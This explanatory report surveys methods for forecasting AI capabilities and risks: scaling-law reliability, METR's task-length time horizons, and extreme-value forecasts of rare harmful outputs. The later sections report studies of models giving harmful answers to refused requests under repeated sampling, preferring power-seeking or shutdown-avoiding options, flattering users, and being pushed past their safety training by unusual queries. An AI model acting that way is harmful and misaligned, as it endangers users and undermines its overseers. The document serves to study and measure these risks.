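In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They tested whether plotting a model's score against a simple transformation of its loss gives a straight line that a forecaster could extend. The fit was close for only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores were very noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse as loss fell, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

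The remaining 61% may still be predictable. A score that stays flat and then rises sharply may follow an S-shaped curve, which a different method could fit. Gadre and colleagues also found clearer trends when they averaged over many tasks, but that average does little to support a safety claim about one dangerous skill.

Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment altered the trends. For example, researchers who compare models trained on different text have to measure each model's loss on the same collection of text. When Lourie, Hu and Cho switched this collection from web pages to computer code, the training text that had looked better for a question-answering task now looked worse. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different patterns between the groups. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's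 results and followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On another test, the trend disappeared because one group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

All these results come from two projects, which may share biases. The three researchers also limited their conclusion to current practice, since better measurement might make the trends more reliable.

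The most misleading pattern is inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest that collected tasks showing this pattern. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth making given the odds, when the outcome went against those odds. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Researchers call a fall followed by a recovery U-shaped scaling. Anyone who had extended the falling part of the curve would have wrongly concluded that larger models were losing the skill.

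### Forecasting GPT-4's coding

Some forecasts of skills have worked. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The company used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and fitted the formula

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is the computation, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm helps because it turns an improvement from 0.1% to 1% into as large a step as one from 1% to 10%. By making many attempts at each problem, researchers can measure progress that a single attempt would almost always miss.

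OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. It showed the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate, and reported that most of the other forecasts were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI made this prediction in advance, but left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs problems that even the small models solve at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. So researchers can use it to forecast how a rare success will become common, but they can't apply it directly to a skill that no small model has shown.

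Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such forecasts are reliable. They used 128 school mathematics problems and Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the curve only to models trained with less computation, then compared its prediction with the known score of the model trained with the most. For single attempts, forecasts were reliable when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's computation. The error was then about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, so a true rate of 5% would be forecast as between 3.7% and 6.7%. When the fit included only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

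The group also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a written-out correct solution. The constants in this formula stabilized much earlier, with models that used 1/100,000 of the target's compute, but the final predictions were about as accurate as those based on compute.

### Using easy tests to predict hard ones

A developer usually trains only a few models of one family, so any curve drawn through them has wide gaps. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fills the gaps by combining 77 public models from 21 families. Some families get more skill out of the same computation than others, so the paper compares models by their scores on standard tests instead. A single combination of these scores, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the differences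 between models, and three combinations accounted for about 97%.

They then assumed that the success rate p on a harder task depends on these three measures through

log(p / (1 − p)) = weighted sum of the measures + constant

This gives an S-shaped curve. If the right-hand side rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, the success rate goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. With only a few models spread over a wide range of sizes, the rise looks like a sudden jump, but the curve is visible with dozens of models.

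The group tested its method on word puzzles and questions in Persian, two of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. It fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with the least computation and tested it on 30 trained with more. For two arithmetic tasks, it fitted the curve to still weaker models, because some of the 47 already had near-perfect scores. The group could often predict when performance would start to rise sharply from models that did only slightly better than chance. It published its formulas in May 2024 and found four months later that they were also accurate for 20 newer models. Of the methods here, this is the closest to weather forecasting, because the group committed to its predictions before comparing them with new data.

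The group also used much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent (a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task). This evidence is more limited, since the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent test, and only GPT-4 on the other.

Kearns (2025) argues in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the main ability measure in this method is mostly a proxy for model size, and that the measures fit the chosen tests too closely. An alternative method, which separates size from ability and allows for errors in the tests, predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately. The formula also needs the new model's scores on standard tests, so a developer making a prediction before training must forecast those scores too, which adds a second source of error.

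### Bringing a skill forward

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, can reveal a skill that is about to appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning makes the jump in performance happen in weaker models. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, measured how far the jump moved, and used this to estimate where it would occur without fine-tuning. On standard tests, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the skill. That range is much smaller than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast, but the method works on tasks where the small models score no better than chance before fine-tuning, which OpenAI's method can't handle.

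### Equal loss, equal skill

Developers can also use one model's results to predict another's. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 snapshots of models during and after training. If two models had learned from the same data and reached the same loss, they did about equally well on other tests. Model size, training settings and even a very different network design had little effect on the curve relating loss to test performance, but changing the training data shifted the whole curve.

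A developer who finds a more efficient design can therefore expect roughly the old skills at the old loss, as long as the data stay the same. But this doesn't show which skills will appear at a loss that no model has reached. Lourie and colleagues, who relied on this finding in their 2026 study of small models, noted that the skills that match a given loss may still be hard to know in advance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured skill by the loss on correct answers, not by the share of questions answered correctly, and one of their models followed the curve on ARC Challenge without ever beating chance.

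### Predicting success on a single task

A user often wants to know whether a model will succeed on the task at hand. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes using a second model to estimate the chance of success from the task and the conditions before the first model runs. If the estimated risk is too high, the system would refuse the task. A slightly weaker system whose failures people can foresee could then be more useful than a stronger one that is hard to predict.

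In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated tasks on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge they demand, and used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would succeed. Their predictor did better than predictors that worked directly from the text of the task, especially on kinds of task absent from the data used to fit them. Fitting such a predictor requires results from the model in question, so for a model that doesn't exist yet, researchers would first have to forecast its abilities.

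### Progress inside the network

Developers might be able to predict a new skill if it builds up inside a model before any score changes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on ten problems with known solutions, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network of points. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of computation and then dropped quickly. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these drops, because loss is a continuous measure.

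For several problems, the researchers looked inside the models for intermediate results that a standard solution would use, such as the carry when adding numbers (the 1 that moves to the next column). They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the carry from the network's internal numbers. The probe began to work while the loss was still flat, so the network was already computing something useful that did not yet improve its answers. Other researchers have measured similar hidden progress in networks that learn modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

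A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the group also erased the carry from the network's internal numbers. In a model that had mastered 16-digit binary addition, this raised the loss from almost zero to 0.03 per digit, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Over the 17 digits of an answer, that loss lowers the typical chance of getting everything right to about 60%. Not every feature passed this test. Erasing a digit of the first number made no difference in 16-digit addition but did great damage in 32-digit addition.

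The method has a serious limitation as an early warning. The researchers knew what to look for because they knew the standard solution to each problem. Nobody has a list of the intermediate results that a language model would need to plan a cyberattack. Many of the early features also faded after the jump, so their presence or absence is not a simple measure of progress.

### Claiming that the next model will lack a dangerous skill

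Suppose a developer gives its current model 100 dangerous tasks and it fails them all. By the rule of three, its true success rate could be as high as about 3%. If each task takes ten steps that must all go right, a 3% success rate means the model gets each step right about 70% of the time. A new model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete about 35% of the tasks. So a model that fails every test could be followed by one that often succeeds. The new model's success rate could be even higher than 35%, because an agent may correct its mistakes.

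The developer can make a much better forecast by scoring the steps separately, attempting each task thousands of times, and fine-tuning the current model on similar tasks. Success on the steps, or rare success on the whole task, is good evidence that the skill is near. If none of these methods finds anything, the next model is more likely to lack the skill, but only if it uses modestly more computation and similar training data. The tests above support forecasts over a factor of 4 to 1,000, depending on the method, and most of them used models far weaker than those on sale in 2026.

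New ways of using a model can also undermine such a forecast. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out their reasoning step by step helped with mathematics problems only above about 10²³ training operations. A developer who had tried this on small models would have dismissed it. Ruan and colleagues later showed that results from weaker models can predict how much the technique helps stronger ones, but this is possible only once someone has thought of the technique.

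A forecast also covers only the skills that someone chose to test. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts any input, so its developers may not know about a skill until a user happens to ask for it. In their example, a game company adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

A forecast of when a skill will appear is a better reason to prepare for the skill than to rule it out. If the forecast is that a dangerous skill may appear, the developer can strengthen its security before training and test the model at intervals during the run. Preparing for a skill that never appears takes some time and money, but wrongly ruling one out could leave the developer unprepared for a dangerous model. The decision to release should therefore rest on tests of the finished model.

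## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss and coding scores from the amount of computation it planned to use. The best-known trend in AI progress is instead plotted only against date. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published it in March 2025. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the number of hours it takes a human expert. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

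If this trend is dependable, a developer could use it to claim, for example, that models will not be able to carry out a month-long cyberattack for another year.

### From human working time to a score

METR's tests up to mid-2026 used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR uses an estimate when it has no reliable time. The AI model being tested then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as pass or fail.

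For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds, and 20% of the time on tasks of about 120 hours. The 20-second and 120-hour figures are extrapolations. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and it had no tasks anywhere near 120 hours long.

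A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, though models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, so a model's chances on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

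### Three doubling times

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The table applies METR's three main estimates to a model with a five-hour horizon.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Five hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | just over 4 months | 7 to 8 times | 35 to 40 hours |
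| November 2026, recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours |

The first estimate, that the horizon doubles every seven months, soon proved too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. At that rate, the horizon would have grown to 3.3 hours a year later, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12. The 95% interval for that measurement was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is above the prediction.

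Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the test. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

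The starting date matters even more. With the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. The first rate multiplies task length by less than four each year, and the second by about 17.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a median of 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40, which is about what a four-month doubling time would give.

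Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was 12 hours. A four-month doubling time would have given about eight hours. The wide interval around the 12-hour estimate includes eight, so this measurement alone did not show that progress had accelerated. But Opus 4.6 also did well on individual long tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months of the forecast period left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of it, and guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours.

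In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also gave a reason why the trend might steepen. Several people can divide a year-long software project into parts that take a few weeks each, though they can't usefully share the fixing of one bug. A model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to complete projects of any length, with some copies planning and others doing the parts. Cotra doubted that this would work fully, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

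In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's first forecast and is well short of the second. The comparison is approximate because METR had changed its tasks again.

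Expectations have been too high before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, testers need tasks that the model fails. By early 2026, METR had few such tasks left. Its set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them.

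In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The method had therefore stopped giving useful estimates for the strongest models, whose dangers matter most, though METR's notice and the widening intervals did alert readers to this limit.

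METR extended the scale in November 2026 with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from this report.

The results were worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Success is easier to reward when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, than when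 success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a similar gap inside companies when it compared extrapolated 80% horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, so the two horizons may measure different things. But someone who reads METR's figure as the length of ordinary work that AI can do could overestimate that length by similar factors.

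### The doubling time is firmer than the horizons

In March 2026 METR published a research note on how much its estimates depend on the choice of curve. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, but real models sometimes do. Fitting these failures makes the curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results being fitted were better.

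Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to about seven hours, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks. METR considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

The human times are also rough. About 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, carried this uncertainty through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every human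 time were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. The reanalysis could not test for this.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, instead estimated this relationship from the data. Their curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. They found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going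 from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of the existing ones, though they did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Another flat stretch could make the horizon jump with little real improvement. Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, the way the Celsius scale does, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

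### Why the line might bend

No theory supports either stage of the trend. METR chose the logistic curve because it is convenient. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted mathematical problems with a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need, and got horizons of a similar size. Release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the steady doubling is only something METR observed.

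Calendar time is also a proxy for several causes. Each year, developers buy more chips, find better algorithms and change how they train models. If one of these speeds up or stalls, the line will bend, and the chart alone can't show which one is responsible.

One bend in the trend came with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, ranging from steady growth to growth that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to models released up to a cut-off date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. It did this for four measures: METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many tests into one score), a mathematics index and a set of unusual coding problems called WeirdML.

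Progress since 2023 had accelerated on the first three but not on WeirdML, perhaps because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Where progress had accelerated, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with horizons on a logarithmic scale. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI could draw that line only after reasoning models existed. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

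Individual models can also score well above the trend. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of Epoch's index, and their scores had risen by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which is five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored only one point above the trend.

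Better algorithms seem to have contributed more to the growth in AI capabilities than extra computation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes capability as the product of training computation and the gains from better methods, so a method that needs half the computation for the same result counts as a factor of two. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations. A forecast based on the number of chips a company plans to buy could therefore miss most of the company's progress. Researchers still need computation to run the experiments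 that help them find better algorithms.

AI now does part of that research, so progress in AI can speed up further progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's progress using internal information. On Anthropic's index, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

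Cotra calculated that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast, because better methods are only one of the two factors. Suppose that progress on methods is proportional to the square root of researchers' work multiplied by computation for experiments. If the computation does not speed up, the work must increase by the square of that speedup, or roughly four to nine times. If AI is supplying that much extra work, better models could speed up the research that produces their successors. This calculation depends on a very simple model of research, but the possibility of such feedback is enough to make a constant doubling time doubtful.

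In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project called this much acceleration very unexpected. The most bullish of them had previously given AI a 50% chance of replacing human AI researchers before 2029. By the update, all of them expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

### How far ahead a safety claim can look

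Suppose a developer's best model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and experts think a certain danger begins at 160 hours, about a month of work. The threshold is two doublings away. At seven months per doubling, the developer would appear to have 14 months, but at 3.6 months per doubling, it has only about seven months.

The true margin may be smaller. If the measured horizon is too low by a factor of two, one of the doublings has already happened. A new model might also be five months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's index. The table subtracts both from the margin, using the 3.6-month doubling time.

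| Danger threshold | Time on the trend | After allowing for measurement error | After also allowing for a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (4 times the current horizon) | 7 months | 3.6 months | none |
| 640 hours (16 times the current horizon) | 14 months | 11 months | 6 months |

Even six months is too generous if a 50% success rate is the wrong standard. An attacker may be satisfied with a 20% success rate. On Opus 4.6's fitted curve, the 20% horizon is about ten times the 50% horizon, a difference equal to a year of progress at the latest rate. The curve may be too shallow, which would exaggerate the difference. But the results for GPT-5 suggest that a model with a low average success rate can still succeed every time at some tasks, and one of those tasks might be dangerous.

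The trend can therefore support a claim that a system will stay below a threshold only if the claim covers just the next few months, current models are very far below the threshold, and the tasks are like the ones METR used. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a result for software can't be used to estimate the horizon for biology. The poor results on judgement are some evidence that today's models can't run a research programme alone, but without a long record of scores on such tasks, we can't estimate how long this will last.

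Deciding when to test again is a safer use of the trend. At 3.6 months per doubling, the length of tasks the best models can complete triples in about six months, so a developer relying on a six-month-old test should assume that the newest models can do tasks three times as long.

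## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Loss, test scores and time horizons describe what a model can do. Once a model is released, people also need to know how often it will do something it shouldn't. Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect failures that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release.

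If a thousand test queries produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as three million per billion queries, by the rule of three. To learn more from the same queries, researchers measure how close each one came to producing a failure.

### Query risk and answer risk

A language model draws its answers at random, so whether a user gets a bad answer depends on chance as well as on the query. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model shows a given behavior in a single answer to it.

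Suppose testers find that one answer in 10,000 is bad. One query in 10,000 may always produce a bad answer while the others never do. This is query risk, which varies from one query to the next. A developer can reduce it by finding the dangerous query and training the model to handle it. Alternatively, every query may have an elicitation probability (the chance that it produces a bad answer) of one in 10,000. This is answer risk, which comes from repeated answers to the same query. There is then no special query to find, and anyone who asks the same question 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

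Real models have both kinds of risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests of a kind the models' developers had trained them to refuse. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most probable token, and then drew 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
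|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic grader judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more with so many answers to judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, about 10% of requests would appear in the last column through grader error alone. That would explain more than half of Olmo's figure, but not most of Llama-3.1's.

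### Extending the line of the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast query risk from a small test.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note what share of the test queries scored at least as high, and fit a straight line relating the logarithm of that share to the score.
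4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. In this family, once the score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of queries above it falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

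The line implies a power law. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Then

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that come from the fitted line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −log Q by the same factor. Suppose this quantity is 10 for the worst query in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000, so that it falls by a fifth each time.

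| Number of queries | −log Q | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | 0.6% |

The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the second measurement had been 8.5 instead of 8, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.2%. If it had been 7.5, the forecast would be 1.5%.

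The same line yields three forecasts that a developer might want:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

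Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models, using 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and 100,000 queries about each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the token probabilities. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

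The method's forecast of the worst query's risk was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of these tests, and in 86% of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. It underestimated the risk in 34% of tests. The group compared it with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The baseline underestimated the risk in 72% of tests.

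The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same tests as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were very small.

The method was better than the baseline at forecasting how many queries would cross a threshold that no test query had crossed. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of six, while the baseline's was between 3.3 and 4 orders of magnitude.

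In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the group drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked each answer for a keyword that signals useful instructions. The average error in forecasting worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

They also tested for misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and multiple-choice questions about matters such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. When no test prompt had made the model favor the bad option, forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. A model's choices on such questions may not match what it does when it acts freely.

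### What the line leaves out

This forecast has more support than the bug curve had, because extreme value theory gives a reason for the line's shape. But the theory applies only far enough into the tail, and ten scores from a small test may not reach that far. Jones and colleagues did not check for each forecast whether one of the other two families fitted better, and they gave no margins of error.

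The fitted line also can't account for a kind of query that the test missed. Suppose one query in 50,000 has an unusual format that makes the model ignore its safety training. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of containing one, and if it contains none, the line will look just as straight as it would if such queries didn't exist.

The longest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many queries as the test, because the group had to run the larger set to check them. The group expects the line to continue to billions of queries. If it does, the worst query in a billion in the example above would have an elicitation probability of 12%, but nobody has tested a forecast that far beyond the test size.

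Developers might also make a model's rare, extreme behavior easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small part and a large part that stands in for deployment. It then trains the agent so that an extreme-value forecast from the small part matches the worst case in the large part. OpenAI took a similar approach to make GPT-4's loss easier to forecast.

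### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecast requires the elicitation probability of each test query, which is hard to measure when it is small. If a query produces a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, testers need tens of thousands of answers to that query for a usable estimate. Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but the same harmful information can be worded in many ways.

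Importance sampling reduces the cost. Testers draw answers from a substitute model that gives bad answers much more often, then correct for the difference. If they draw k answers, the estimate for the original model is

(1/k) × sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where x is an answer, h(x) is 1 if the answer is bad and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the substitute give to it. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight.

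Suppose the original gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times and the substitute gives one half the time, with each bad answer 5,000 times as likely as it was in the original. Each bad answer then has a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 answers from the substitute, about 250 will be bad, so the estimated rate for the original is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. If testers took 500 answers from the original instead, they would see no bad answers 95% of the time.

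Angell and colleagues used this method on the same five models. Their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

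### When the substitute misses a route

Importance sampling is correct on average if the substitute can produce every bad answer that the original can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. In the example above, suppose half of the original's bad answers are of a second type, which the substitute gives only one time in a million. A sample of 500 will almost never contain one, so the estimate will be about half the true value. Repeating the calculation will usually give the same wrong result, which can be mistaken for confirmation. If such an answer does appear, its weight is 50, and the estimate jumps to about 1,000 times the true value.

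Long answers make this worse, because the weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the substitute makes every token in a 50-token answer 10% less likely, the answer's weight is about 190.

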